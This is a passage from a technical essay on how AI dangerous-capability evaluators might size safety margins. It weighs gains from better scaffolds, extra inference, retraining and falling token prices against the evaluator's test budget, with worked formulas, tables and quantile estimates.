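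These figures describe the models of 2020 to 2023, and some of them were too high even then. A compute-equivalent gain can be large because the larger model in the comparison is weak. The survey's first estimate for chain-of-thought prompting was a gain of 9 or more on several benchmarks. That estimate was based on Google's PaLM models, the largest of which had been trained on too little text for its size. With better-trained models, Davidson and colleagues found gains of only 1.2 to 2 on seven of eight datasets. On the eighth, the larger model did worse than the smaller one, so the calculation gave no meaningful result.

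Extrapolation can also produce absurd results. On the MATH benchmark, a straight-line fit implied that cleaner training data and majority voting together were worth 1.2 million times more training compute. For many agents there is no gain to calculate, because a model without tools can't browse the web or run a program, however much training it has had. Davidson and colleagues suspected that combining several enhancements yields less than the product of their separate gains, but they had too little data to check.

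### METR's attempt to improve GPT-4

In a March 2024 experiment, METR (2024) measured such gains directly by running a series of agents on 195 moderately easy tasks, including programming, repairing servers and answering science questions, with 500,000 tokens per task. OpenAI's own post-training raised GPT-4's success rate from 5% for the raw pre-trained version to 30% for the June 2023 version.

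METR then kept that version and added tools to the scaffold for browsing, editing files and structured reasoning. In the most elaborate scaffold, the model generated eight possible actions at every step, and a reward model trained on 8,947 human ratings picked the best. These changes raised the success rate only from 30% to 38%, which was not a statistically significant difference. All the agents' performance had levelled off by 500,000 tokens, so a larger budget would probably not have changed the comparison much.

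METR did not convert the 8 points into training compute, but a rough conversion is possible. Switching its best agent from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4 made about as much difference as OpenAI's post-training, or 26 points, and Davidson and colleagues estimated that GPT-4 had about ten times the training compute of GPT-3.5. If scores rise evenly with the logarithm of compute, the gain from the better scaffold is

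$$10^{8/26} \approx 2$$

The scaffolds represent about a year of METR's work, so the result is not far from Anthropic's informal estimate of a factor of three a year for all post-training improvements. The result could easily be wrong, since OpenAI has not published the training compute of either model and the 8 points may be partly due to chance. METR also had no access to the weights and expected substantial further improvement to be possible.

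METR's guidelines for evaluators, published alongside the experiment, are designed to anticipate some of the later gains. Evaluators read the failed runs and judge how easily someone could fix each failure. If a model refuses a task, or submits an unchecked answer with most of its budget left, the failure is "spurious", and the evaluators fix it or count the run as a success. If the model misunderstands a difficult technical concept, the failure is "real". The evaluators try to remove such failures on a separate set of practice tasks, but accept any that remain in the final test.

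The evaluators then declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model dramatically, and that their safety margin covers the gains from more elicitation, scale or time. METR recommends checking this afterwards by asking another team to do better and by comparing the projection with the model's later performance. Under METR's example protocol, a developer adjusts the measured score for further scaling or for "n months of elicitation effort" before comparing it with a danger threshold. METR gives no figure for this adjustment and refers to the GPT-4 experiment, which METR says supports only "very approximate" estimates.

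Sorting failures in this way can miss a gain from a future scaffold. The guidelines count it as a real failure when a model can't compress a long task to fit its context window. Scaffolds have since become much better at this. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, tested a scaffold that shortens old tool results as the window fills and steps in when the model repeats itself or stalls. With a 20,480-token window, it raised the number of programming tasks solved from 43 to 72 out of 169, using the same model and time limit. An evaluator who followed the guidelines in 2024 could have counted many of those failures as limits of the model.

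### How much scaffolds change current scores

Current models usually have far more room than that, and the choice among good scaffolds now seems to matter little for programming. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in three widely used coding scaffolds (Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode). They also repeated runs unchanged to measure how much scores vary by chance. On the 45 hardest tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering benchmark, switching scaffolds changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, the same as repeating a run unchanged.

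On a larger set of 445 tasks, Liu and Han could rule out a difference of more than 5 points in eight of twelve comparisons. The four exceptions all involved OpenCode, which trailed the other two scaffolds by 8 to 9 points with one model. With a different model, on the 45 hardest tasks, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points. Liu and Han also cite a study that ran a fixed model on 35 successive releases of a single scaffold. The model made no significant gain across the releases, while its token use nearly doubled. This study is the most direct evidence on progress over time, though it covers only one product.

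METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for longer tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 did about equally well in Claude Code and in one of METR's simple general-purpose scaffolds, with a budget of 8 million tokens in each. Quadrupling the token budget for Claude Code barely changed the result. GPT-5 did no better in OpenAI's Codex than in another METR scaffold.

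Larger effects appear outside programming. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared three scaffolds on general-assistant tasks, which involve browsing and reading files. On the harder of two levels, the choice of scaffold changed Claude Opus 4.7's score by up to 28 points. This excludes runs affected by a software fault, and counting them as failures reduces the difference to 14 points. The simplest scaffold also had different web tools from the other two, which may explain some of the gap. The results did not support Starace's prediction that more capable models would depend less on the scaffold.

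Some scaffolds save money without raising the score. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) reports that tokens per solved task differed by a factor of 40 across three scaffolds and two models, while success rates for the same model differed by at most 8 points. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues found that some scaffolds designed for a particular benchmark matched the accuracy of general-purpose ones at about a hundredth of the cost. If a misuser's model still improves with more inference, this saving is equivalent to a 100-fold larger budget, or about 25 times more training compute at Ord's rate of 0.7. Gundlach and colleagues warn that the specialised scaffolds may be overfitted to their benchmarks, but a misuser with a single goal might not need a scaffold that works on other tasks.

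The largest improvement since 2023 came from new training rather than a new scaffold. Epoch AI estimated a gain of about tenfold for the early reasoning models, from probably less than 20% more training compute. For one version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the gain was four times larger on competition mathematics than on GPQA Diamond, and about a tenth of the benchmarks Epoch AI examined showed essentially no improvement. Usually only the developer can add this kind of training to a closed model, and it can retest the model afterwards, but anyone with the skill and compute can add it to a model whose weights are published.

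### Counting extra inference only once

About half of that tenfold gain came from longer reasoning, which the exchange rate already covers. The rate also covers the inference used to generate the verifier's 100 solutions. Suppose a misuser can use 200 times as much inference compute as the evaluator did. At a rate of 0.7, this is equivalent to 41 times as much training compute. If the evaluator then multiplies by 26 to allow for a future verifier, the margin exceeds 1,000. But running the verifier would take the entire 200-fold increase, so the evaluator has counted the same inference twice.

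The table compares several gains from Davidson and colleagues with what the extra inference alone would be worth at Ord's rate:

| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | Increase in inference | Worth of that inference at a rate of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier choosing among 100 solutions | more than 26 | 200 times | 41 |
| LATS, an agent that searches over possible actions | more than 10 | 80 times | 21 |
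| 1,000 times more AlphaCode samples | more than 100 | 1,000 times | 126 |
| Training a verifier on each step of a solution instead of the final answer | about 8 | none | 1 |
| AlphaCode's better fine-tuning and selection | more than 6 | less than 2 times | less than 1.6 |
| Toolformer, a model trained to use a calculator and search engine | more than 20 on some tasks | none | 1 |

For the verifier, LATS and the extra AlphaCode samples, the extra inference is equivalent to more training compute than the measured gain. These gains are lower bounds, so the techniques may still add something beyond the extra inference, but the figures don't show it. The other three enhancements need little or no extra inference, so an evaluator can add nearly all of their gain to the margin.

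*AI Agents That Matter* (2024) compares LATS with a baseline that simply retries on HumanEval, the programming benchmark from which Davidson and colleagues took their estimate. LATS with GPT-4 showed no gain over the baseline despite its higher cost. It solved 88.0% of the problems for $134.50, while the baseline solved 92.0% for $2.51.

An evaluator can avoid the double count by measuring a scaffold's gain at equal inference spending. Let *E*(*s*, *I*) be the logarithm of a model's effective compute with scaffold *s* and inference budget *I*. The evaluator uses the current scaffold *s*₀ and budget *I*₀, and the misuser will have a later scaffold *s*₁ and a larger budget *I*₁. The whole difference between them is

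$$\underbrace{E(s_0, I_1) - E(s_0, I_0)}_{\text{extra inference}} + \underbrace{E(s_1, I_1) - E(s_0, I_1)}_{\text{better scaffold}}$$

The exchange rate gives the part of the gain due to extra inference. Comparing the old and new scaffolds at the same inference budget gives the part due to the scaffold itself, because neither scaffold gets extra inference.

The half of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's gain that Epoch AI attributes to reasoning training is a factor of about three. Applying the rule reduces even this half, because the model still wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor with extended thinking off. At the rate of 0.4 to 0.5 implied by Epoch AI's figures for the same model, those tokens account for a factor of about 1.5, which leaves a factor of about two for the training itself.

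The formula compares the scaffolds at the misuser's budget, which is usually larger than the evaluator's. A comparison at a small budget can mislead, because some scaffolds help only in long runs. The AISI scaffold that summarises older text starts summarising only after 130,000 tokens, so a test that stopped at 100,000 would show no benefit from it. The evaluator should compare scaffolds at several budgets, up to the largest it can run, and check whether the gap between them grows.

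The comparison should count all the compute each scaffold actually used, including the tokens a verifier reads, rather than its cap. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that scores rose significantly when Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, test environments and token limits in February 2026. Because all three changed at once, the scores don't show how much of the rise came from the scaffold.

METR's rough factor of two is a reasonable allowance for a year of better scaffolds when the model is closed and users can change only the prompts and tools, though the recent results on programming suggest it may be too high. A misuser who has the weights can also retrain the model. The survey's examples suggest that retraining could give a factor of 5 to 10 or more on particular tasks, with little or no extra inference.

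## Falling inference prices over a model's deployment

Inference also tends to get cheaper after a test, so a misuser with a fixed budget in dollars may be able to run the same model for much longer two years later. If the price of a token falls by a factor of *r* each year, the same money buys *r*ᵀ times as many tokens after *T* years. In OOM, the budget shortfall grows by

$$\Delta S = T \log_{10} r$$

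If the price halves every year, the shortfall grows by 0.3 OOM a year. If it falls tenfold every year, the shortfall grows by 1 OOM a year. If the price rises, *r* is below 1 and the shortfall shrinks.

*T* is measured from the date of the test. An evaluator who repeats the test on the same dollar budget after prices fall also gets more tokens, so *T* restarts from the new test. The developer of a closed model can retest every few months and restrict the model if the result is alarming. For a model with published weights, *T* has no natural end, so evaluators have to choose a horizon.

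The difficulty is choosing *r*. Published estimates run from about 1.2 to 900, mainly because they follow different prices.

### Three different prices

The same-model price is what a user pays for a token from one model with unchanged weights. The capability price is the lowest price at which any model on the market reaches a given score. The frontier price is what a user pays for a token from the newest leading model.

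After GPT-4's release, the price of matching its performance fell much faster than the price of OpenAI's flagship model. In a price table compiled by Epoch AI, GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023, averaged over three input tokens for every output token. By December 2024, Microsoft's small model Phi 4 scored higher than GPT-4 on GPQA Diamond and cost $0.12, about 310 times less. OpenAI's flagship in May 2024, GPT-4o, cost $7.50, a fifth of GPT-4's launch price. Both declines came from newer models and did not make tokens from the original GPT-4 any cheaper.

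### What the published estimates measure

Epoch AI estimated how quickly the capability price falls. For each benchmark and score, it went through the models in order of release, kept each one that reached the score at a record low price, and fitted an exponential trend to those prices. Across six benchmarks, the price fell by a factor of between 9 and 900 per year, with a median of 50. When only data from January 2024 onwards was used, the median was 200.

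The record low prices for matching GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond were each set by a different model, six in all from five developers, so the trend does not show how the price of any single model changed. Some of the steepest trends also cover only a few months. The price of matching Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the same test fell from $6.00 to $0.18 in under eight months, a 33-fold drop that extrapolates to about 260-fold over a full year.

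In the essay that also compares training and inference on GPQA Diamond, Ruiloba Portilla tracked the cheapest models in the same way, but used the cost of running the whole Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a collection of benchmarks, rather than the price per token, because models differ in how many tokens they need. The median fall was 73-fold a year, close to Scher's estimate of 82-fold for prices per token. The average weighted by each trend's statistical precision was 32,000-fold, mostly because of one trend that started from o1, which was expensive per token and used a great many tokens. Without that trend, it was 27-fold.

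*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) reports that prices fell 5- to 10-fold a year. It also measured the cost of running benchmarks, but it included more models and used only prices from April 2024 onwards. The rate depended strongly on the score. On GPQA Diamond, the price fell 31-fold a year for the highest band of scores and 1.7-fold for the lowest.

Frontier prices have shown almost no trend. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, estimates that flagship prices take 3.59 years to halve, a fall of about 1.2-fold a year, but the fitted curve explains only 3% of the variation. Cheaper classes of model halved in price every 1.1 to 1.55 years. Du counted a model as a flagship only if it cost more than $5 per million input tokens, which probably hides part of the fall because it would exclude any leading model launched at a much lower price.

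| Estimate | Price | Fall per year | Added to the shortfall over two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, full range | Capability | 9 to 900 | 1.9 to 5.9 OOM |
| Epoch AI, median | Capability | 50 | 3.4 OOM |
| Ruiloba Portilla, median | Capability | 73 | 3.7 OOM |
| Ruiloba Portilla, weighted, without the o1 trend | Capability | 27 | 2.9 OOM |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Capability | 5 to 10 | 1.4 to 2.0 OOM |
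| Du, flagship models | Frontier | 1.2 | 0.2 OOM |

### Why a margin needs the price of one model

A compute margin applies only to the model that the evaluator tested. If a misuser switches to a cheaper model that performs equally well, the threat comes from that model, which needs its own test and margin.

The capability price is still useful to a government that wants to know how soon many people could afford a dangerous capability, whichever model provides it. A task that needs $1 million of inference today would cost $400 in two years if prices fell 50-fold a year, and about $111,000 if they fell 3-fold a year.

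Much of the fall in the capability price doesn't make older models cheaper to use. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues distinguish two kinds of progress in *How fast is algorithmic progress in AI inference*. Newer models need fewer active weights for the same quality, thanks to overtraining, better architectures and distillation, in which a small model learns from a large one. Providers also find ways to run models at a lower cost per weight, and only this second kind of progress makes an existing model cheaper.

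Their data suggest that the first kind accounts for a large share. They compared the prices of older and newer models at roughly the same time, in mid-2025, when providers could run all of them on current hardware. The cheapest open model of a given quality cost about 3 to 12 times less for each year later it was released, depending on the method. Hardware progress can't explain this difference, so most of it probably comes from the models themselves.

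An evaluator who uses the capability price and also allows for later improvements to the model counts some progress twice. Suppose a new training method lets a model with a tenth as many weights match today's model, and the capability price falls tenfold. The evaluator adds 1 OOM to the shortfall, which is equivalent to five times more training compute at Ord's rate of 0.7. If the evaluator also includes a fivefold compute-equivalent gain for better training methods, that one method widens the margin by a factor of 25. A new scaffold that solves tasks with fewer tokens can also be counted twice, as a lower cost per solved task and as a scaffold gain.

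Cheaper chips and better serving software belong in the price term. Better scaffolds and further training, including distillation into a smaller model, belong with the compute-equivalent gains. Quantization, which stores the weights with fewer bits, requires no new training, so it can go in the price term if the model still performs about as well.

### How fast one model gets cheaper

Developers rarely change the price of an existing closed model. Gundlach and colleagues found only one case in their dataset of a change to a proprietary model's token price. There are older exceptions, such as GPT-3, which fell from $60 to $20 per million tokens in September 2022. But an evaluator can usually assume that *r* is close to 1 for as long as the developer sells the model.

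The developer's own costs may fall even if its prices do not. Dwarkesh's *Why compute might get 10x more expensive* puts Anthropic's inference margin at 40% in 2025 and probably above 80% for Claude Fable in 2026. For a single model at a constant price, a rise from 40% to 80% would mean that the cost per token had fallen by a factor of three, from 60% of the price to 20%. Paying customers would not benefit, but a thief who had copied the weights could run the model at cost.

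Competition keeps the price of open models closer to cost, because any company with suitable chips can offer them. Few published figures follow one open model over time, however. Epoch AI's table has two clear cases, both from Meta's Llama 2 family:

| Model | December 2023 | April 2024 | Fall, extrapolated to a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-7B | $0.20 | $0.13 | 3.2-fold |
| Llama 2-13B | $0.35 | $0.22 | 3.8-fold |

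The table also lists the chat version of the 13-billion-weight model at $0.56 in July 2023. It is the same size, so it should cost about as much to run, and the fall from July to April is also about 3.5-fold a year. These are small, old models in a young market. Each price is a median across providers, so it can change when a provider enters or leaves, even if no provider cuts its price.

Another approach is to add up the causes. In the simplest case analysed by Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, a provider runs the model on one chip with short texts. The cost of a token is then

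$$\text{cost} = h \cdot \max\left(\frac{pN}{bB},\ \frac{2N}{C}\right)$$

where *h* is the rent of the chip per second, *N* the number of weights and *p* the number of bytes that store each weight. The chip reads *B* bytes per second from memory, performs *C* operations per second and handles *b* requests at once. The first term in the brackets is the time to read the weights, which all *b* requests share. The second is the time for the arithmetic, about two operations per weight. The two can run in parallel, so only the longer one counts.

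For an existing model, *N* is fixed, but a provider can still change everything else. Newer chips offer more operations and faster memory for the same rent, and quantization reduces *p*. Serving more requests at once spreads the time spent reading the weights over more users, until arithmetic becomes the limit. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) calculates this effect for Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion weights, on a rack of 72 chips. Larger batches save money up to about 870 simultaneous users with inputs of 8,000 tokens, but only up to about 130 with inputs of 25,000 tokens.

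Batching affects the cost of misuse because someone who runs a model privately can't share the chips with other customers. A single long run could then cost far more per token than the market price, while hundreds of parallel attempts could share a batch and so cost less per token. A user who can wait also pays less. In a slightly fuller version of Erdil's model, the fastest possible service for a large model costs about three times the minimum per token.

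Hardware progress alone is fairly slow. Gundlach and colleagues use an estimate that the cost of a given level of hardware performance falls by 30% a year, a factor of 1.4. Software can add larger but less regular gains. In speculative decoding, for example, a small draft model proposes several tokens and the main model checks them all in one pass. Epoch AI estimates that this raises total output 1.6- to 2-fold. Combined with two years of hardware progress, a gain of that size would make a model 3.3 to 4.1 times cheaper to run, or about 1.8 to 2 times a year. Most large providers probably use speculative decoding already, so a model released today would need another improvement of similar size to match that rate.

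Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of a given level of capability fell about 4.6-fold a year among open models. That fall reflects better models as well as cheaper serving, so the price of running the same model should usually fall more slowly. This makes 4.6-fold a rough ceiling, and a 3-fold yearly fall is a cautious assumption for an open model, near the upper end of what the evidence supports.

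### When supply runs short

The cost of running large models may have temporarily stopped falling in 2026. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run a model of fixed size grows 3.4-fold a year, while demand for tokens at current prices grows roughly tenfold. The demand estimate is uncertain because it is based on token counts from Google and the wider industry, which don't show how large the models were. Epoch AI expects that, if the gap is real, tokens from large models will become more expensive and everyday users will move to smaller ones. The price of a given level of capability could then keep falling while the price of running the same model rises.

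A compute shortage would affect long tasks first. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's newest chips, running Kimi K2.6, could together produce 20 billion output tokens per second with inputs of 8,000 tokens, but only 500 million with inputs of 128,000. An agent that attacks a network for hours may well work with inputs of that length.

Computing prices rose in 2026. The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute* reported in the spring that the prices of GPUs, the chips that run most AI models, had jumped by nearly 50%. Half of the providers contacted for SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* had sold out of two older Nvidia chips, the H100 and H200. A 50% rise in chip rents reduces the shortfall by 0.18 orders of magnitude (OOM), slightly more than a year of hardware progress adds to it.

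Memory is scarce too, and generating text depends heavily on it because the chip has to read the weights again for each new token. According to IDC's *Global Memory Shortage Crisis* (2025), demand from AI data centres had outstripped supply by late 2025. AI orders and supply agreements now take up about half of the available memory capacity, according to IDC's latest forecast, from December 2026 (reported in Gangwar, 2026, *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more*, Android Authority). Prices are still rising, and IDC expects relief only in the second half of 2028. New capacity will probably go to AI and servers first, so the shortage may hurt people who want to run open models on home computers more than those who rent chips in data centres.

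A two-year deployment that began now would fall almost entirely within this shortage. That gives an evaluator reason to doubt a steady 3-fold fall in prices, but it is a weak reason to reduce the margin, because a misuser can wait for the lowest price during the deployment. If chip rents rise by half in the first year and fall to half their original level in the second, the misuser can spend the whole budget at the end and get twice as many tokens as on the day of the test. An evaluator who expects a shortage can set the price term to zero but shouldn't make it negative, unless the misuser has to act soon.

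### A two-year example

Suppose that an evaluator uses AISI's standard cap of 2.5 million tokens. A misuser has the same amount of money for one task but spends it two years later. The two budgets were equal on the day of the test, so the whole shortfall comes from the change in price:

| | 3-fold yearly fall | 50-fold yearly fall |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in tokens | 9 times | 2,500 times |
| Added shortfall | 0.95 OOM | 3.4 OOM |
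| Tokens for the task | 22.5 million | 6.25 billion |
| Equivalent training compute at a rate of 0.7 | 4.7 times | about 240 times |

For a budget of this size, the choice of price series alone changes the result by a factor of about 50, which is more than most disagreements over the exchange rate would change it. The 3-fold case stays below 50 million tokens, where AISI's capture-the-flag curves were still rising. In the 50-fold case, the misuser would have 125 times 50 million tokens, and no published curve shows whether the extra tokens would help.

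For a closed model with a constant list price, the added shortfall is zero. For an open model, price falls of 1.4-fold a year (hardware progress alone) to 3.8-fold a year (the faster of the Llama cases) would add 0.3 to 1.2 OOM over two years. An evaluator could narrow this range with little effort by recording every few months what several providers charge for the same open model.

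## Turning a budget shortfall into a compute margin: a worked calculation

Falling prices increase the number of tokens a misuser can buy, the exchange rate converts those tokens into training compute, and later scaffolds add a further gain. The formula below combines these effects into one margin. It is built from published inputs, most of them measured on games, mathematics and programming, and doesn't come from any developer's safety policy. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) advises policymakers to treat test results as lower bounds and keep conservative safety margins, and an evaluator needs a number to follow that advice.

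### The formula

$$M = \min\big(e\,(s+p),\ S\big) + g$$

All the quantities are in orders of magnitude (OOM) except *e*, the exchange rate, which earlier formulas called *r*.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *M* | The compute margin |
| *s* | The budget shortfall on the day of the test |
| *p* | The increase, by the end of the deployment, in the tokens that the same money buys |
| *e* | The OOM of training compute that one OOM of inference replaces |
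| *S* | The most training compute that extra inference can replace, counted from the evaluator's budget |
| *g* | The gain from later scaffolds and further training, at equal inference |

If *e* × (*s* + *p*) exceeds *S*, the formula uses *S* instead, because the model has stopped improving by then. The cap does not apply to the scaffold gain, because that gain is measured by comparing scaffolds on the same number of tokens.

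### Three cases

In *RL for LLMs*, a 2026 lecture at Stanford, the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown puts the budget of a typical safety evaluation below $100 and says that a state could easily spend $10 million on inference. The evaluation budget is therefore too small by a factor of at least 100,000, or 5 orders of magnitude.

The cases below are hypothetical and less extreme. The evaluator spends $1,000 on an attempt, the limit Anthropic set in 2023, and the misuser has $1 million for the same task, so *s* is 3.

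| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price fall *p* | 0.3 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Exchange rate *e* | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1 |
| *e* × (*s* + *p*) | 1.65 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Cap *S* | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Scaffold gain *g* | 0.7 | 1 | 1.5 |
| **Margin *M*** | **1.7** | **3** | **4.5** |
| As a factor | 50 | 1,000 | 32,000 |

The exchange rates span Ord's range. The low price fall assumes two years of hardware progress alone, and the middle one assumes two years in which the price of an open model falls threefold each year. The high value is pessimistic because it implies a 5.6-fold fall each year, above the rough ceiling of 4.6. The caps of 1 and 3 OOM are Epoch AI's 2023 estimates for answers that are hard and easy to check, respectively, and 2 OOM is its general figure for what extra inference might achieve. The scaffold gains match the 5- to 30-fold range that Davidson and colleagues found.

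### The cap decides all three

In every case the product *e* × (*s* + *p*) exceeds *S*, so the formula caps it at *S*. Without the cap, the margins would be 2.35, 3.8 and 6 OOM, or factors of about 220, 6,300 and one million.

In the middle case, the cap means that someone with $72,000 gets as much out of the model as someone with $1 million or a state with $10 million. An evaluator should believe this only if the cap comes from a good measurement, and there is none at these budgets. The middle case assumes that the model's performance keeps improving up to about 720 times the tokens used in the test, which would have cost $720,000 on the day of the test. AISI's curves end at 50 or 100 million tokens, which cost roughly $10 to $85 per run. Even on Zero Energy, the hardest of its cyber tests, the median cost for GPT-6 Astra was only $429. The published curves therefore stop before the point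 where the misuser in this example begins to outspend the evaluator.

Less formal evidence suggests that the cap is much higher for current models than it was for GPT-3. In No Priors' *Why Traditional Benchmarks Fail Modern AI Models* (2026), a podcast interview, Brown says that GPT-3 could do little more with $10 million than with $10, so *S* was close to zero for that model. Brown adds that GPT-5.5, in a reasonably good scaffold, can work for weeks before it levels off on some benchmarks. These remarks don't establish how much higher the cap is.

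A deadline may lower the cap again, because a single run can spend only a limited amount per hour. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost $168. If such a run takes about five hours, the model spends $34 an hour and would need more than three years to spend $1 million. To spend that much within a month, a misuser would have to run about 40 copies at once. Brown notes in a lecture that parallel methods, such as keeping the best of many answers, are faster but use compute less efficiently than one long chain of thought. McFadyen and colleagues found that separate attempts helped newer models less. A cap measured on single long runs could therefore be too high for a misuser with a short deadline, unless several copies can divide the work.

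An evaluator who measures a saturation point in tokens still has to convert it using the exchange rate *e*. If extra inference helps for *u* OOM beyond the test budget, then *S* = *e* × *u*. In the middle case, *u* is about 2.9, so rates between 0.5 and 1 give values of *S* between 1.4 and 2.9 OOM.

The cap also depends on where the test stopped. If the evaluator in the middle case had spent only $100, extra inference between $100 and $1,000 would also have been useful, adding 0.7 OOM and raising *S* to 2.7. For Brown's state with $10 million, the margin would then be 3.7 OOM, a factor of about 5,000. Spending $1,000 instead of $100 on each test reduces this margin by a factor of five, and the reduction doesn't depend on any assumption about what happens above $1,000.

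### Overlap between the cap and the scaffold gain

Some scaffolds, such as those that summarise old text, help by letting a model use more tokens. If the evaluator measured *S* with such a scaffold and then includes the scaffold's benefit in *g*, they count the same improvement twice. In the middle case, the margin ranges from 2 OOM if the overlap is complete to 3 OOM if there is none.

The values of *g* in the table are probably too high for a closed model, because some of the gains that Davidson and colleagues collected include extra inference. For a user who can change only prompts and tools, METR's experiment suggests a gain of roughly a factor of two, or 0.3 OOM. With that value, the three margins fall to 1.3, 2.3 and 3.3 OOM.

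But adding separate gains can also underestimate the total. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many capability breakthroughs come from combined improvements. Their example is a cyber agent that needs both a good scaffold to recognise vulnerabilities and a lot of inference to try many exploits, where either alone might achieve little. They also expect complex scaffolds to help more as the underlying model improves, so a gain measured on last year's model may understate the gain on the next model.

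Goemans and colleagues describe another source of capability that the formula leaves out. A government could connect a model to classified data or special equipment that no tester has. They note that specialised data has sometimes improved performance as much as a 1,000-fold increase in pre-training compute. For the few actors with such assets, this could add another 3 OOM, as much as the entire middle margin.

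### From three cases to a quantile

The low and high cases set every input to its extreme at once, so they show the range but not how likely its ends are. An evaluator can instead give each input a probability distribution and calculate the distribution of the margin. With smooth distributions, a computer draws thousands of random sets of inputs and applies the formula to each, which is called Monte Carlo simulation. A simpler version needs no computer:

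1. Give the low, middle and high values of *e*, *p*, *S* and *g* probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%.
2. Calculate the margin for all 81 combinations, each weighted by its probability.
3. Sort the results and find the value that the margin stays at or below with the chosen probability, such as 90%.

The cases and their probabilities are invented. The table shows the margin in OOM, first with independent inputs, then with one input known exactly, and finally with all four inputs low, all middle or all high.

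| Assumption | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent inputs | 2.0 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Independent, *e* known to be 0.7 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Independent, *S* known to be 2 | 2.7 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| All inputs move together | 1.7 | 3.0 | 4.5 |

Knowing the exchange rate exactly leaves all three figures unchanged, while knowing the cap shrinks the gap between the 10th and 90th percentiles from 1.8 to 0.8 OOM. For large shortfalls like this one, an evaluator with money for only one measurement should therefore spend it on finding where the model stops improving.

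The median is 3 OOM in every row, but a safety margin should cover more than half of the possibilities. If the inputs are independent, an evaluator who reports the 90th percentile uses a factor of about 6,300 and accepts a one-in-ten chance that the true margin is larger. If the inputs move together, the 90th percentile is a factor of about 32,000.

This widening happens because independent errors partly cancel, while correlated ones add up. When the cap applies, the margin is simply *S* + *g*, and its variance is

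$$\sigma_M^2 = \sigma_S^2 + \sigma_g^2 + 2\rho\,\sigma_S\,\sigma_g$$

where ρ is the correlation between the two. In this example, the standard deviation rises from 0.76 OOM with no correlation to 0.99 OOM when *S* and *g* move together.

There are good reasons to expect some correlation. Both *p* and *g* grow with the length of the deployment, and both are larger for a model with published weights, because providers compete on price and users can retrain it. Tasks that give a model quick feedback probably allow both a longer useful range of inference and larger gains from scaffolds. The exchange rate and the cap may move in opposite directions, since the longest span in Epoch AI's survey came with the lowest rate, but a lower rate hardly changes the margin once the cap applies. Assuming independence would therefore probably make the 90th percentile too low.

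### What a sixfold buffer covers

The same arithmetic shows how far Anthropic's old buffer would have gone if the company had used all of it for a misuser's larger budget. With no price fall and no scaffold gain, a buffer *b* covers a shortfall of

$$s = \frac{\log_{10} b}{e}$$

A sixfold buffer is 0.78 OOM of training compute (log₁₀ 6). At the Hex rate of 0.85, this covers 0.92 OOM of inference, or about an 8-fold budget shortfall. At the AlphaCode rate of 0.67, it covers 1.17 OOM, or about 15-fold. Starting from $1,000 per attempt, the buffer would have covered a misuser with a budget of roughly $8,000 to $15,000 per attempt.

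To protect against someone with $1 million, Anthropic would have had to spend about $68,000 per attempt at the AlphaCode rate, or $122,000 at the Hex rate. Alternatively, the exchange rate would have had to be 0.26 or lower, which is below almost all the measured rates for tasks where extra inference helps.

Even these figures make no allowance for later changes. At the Hex rate, two years of threefold price falls would use up the buffer even if the misuser had no more money than the evaluator. A twofold gain from better scaffolds would cut the buffer left for a budget shortfall from sixfold to threefold, enough to cover only a misuser with about four to five times the test budget.

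### Comparing with the next model up

A margin becomes useful once an evaluator can relate it to a hazardous task. The most direct way is to check how a model with *M* more OOM of effective compute performed on the same test budget. This can work for a developer's smaller models, since the developer has often trained a larger one, but no such comparison exists yet for a leading model. At the growth rate Anthropic estimated for effective compute, about 35-fold a year, the low margin equals 1.1 years of progress, the middle margin 1.9 years and the high margin 2.9 years. An evaluator using the middle case would have to ask whether the best model of late 2028, on a $1,000 budget, could do serious harm.

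The step to the next model is a natural unit for small margins. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark whose tasks combine several kinds of reasoning, places each model at each reasoning effort on a common scale of ability. Raising the effort from low to high improved several models by 0.6 to 0.9 units, about the distance between two frontier models. Claude Opus 4.6 gained 0.92. Goemans and colleagues cite a similar case, in which DeepSeek-V3.2 outperformed the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens.

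*GIM* also shows why an evaluator can't keep adding steps. At its highest setting, GPT-5.4 Pro gained only 0.012 units over the next-highest setting, well within the measurement error. An evaluator who assumed each increase in effort was worth another model would overestimate the margin for a model near this plateau.

Comparisons with past models can test the method. If the middle case had been right two years ago, a leading model from late 2024 with $1 million of inference should match today's models with $1,000. According to AISI, longer runs mostly added cost for cyber tasks until late 2025, so the middle case would probably have been much too large for those models, though it might still be right for current ones. Running an old model on harmless tasks at a range of budgets would show how quickly *S* has grown.

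### Fitting a trend within one family

When no stronger model exists, an evaluator can extrapolate from weaker ones. The evaluator tests several models from one family on the same hazardous tasks with the same budget, fits a curve of their scores against training compute, and extends it by *M*.

Suppose that three models, each with ten times more training compute than the last, score 2%, 5% and 12%. On the Rasch scale, the score rises by about 0.95 units per OOM. Extending this line from the largest model predicts:

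- with the low margin (1.7 OOM), a score of 41%
- with the middle margin (3 OOM), a score of 70%
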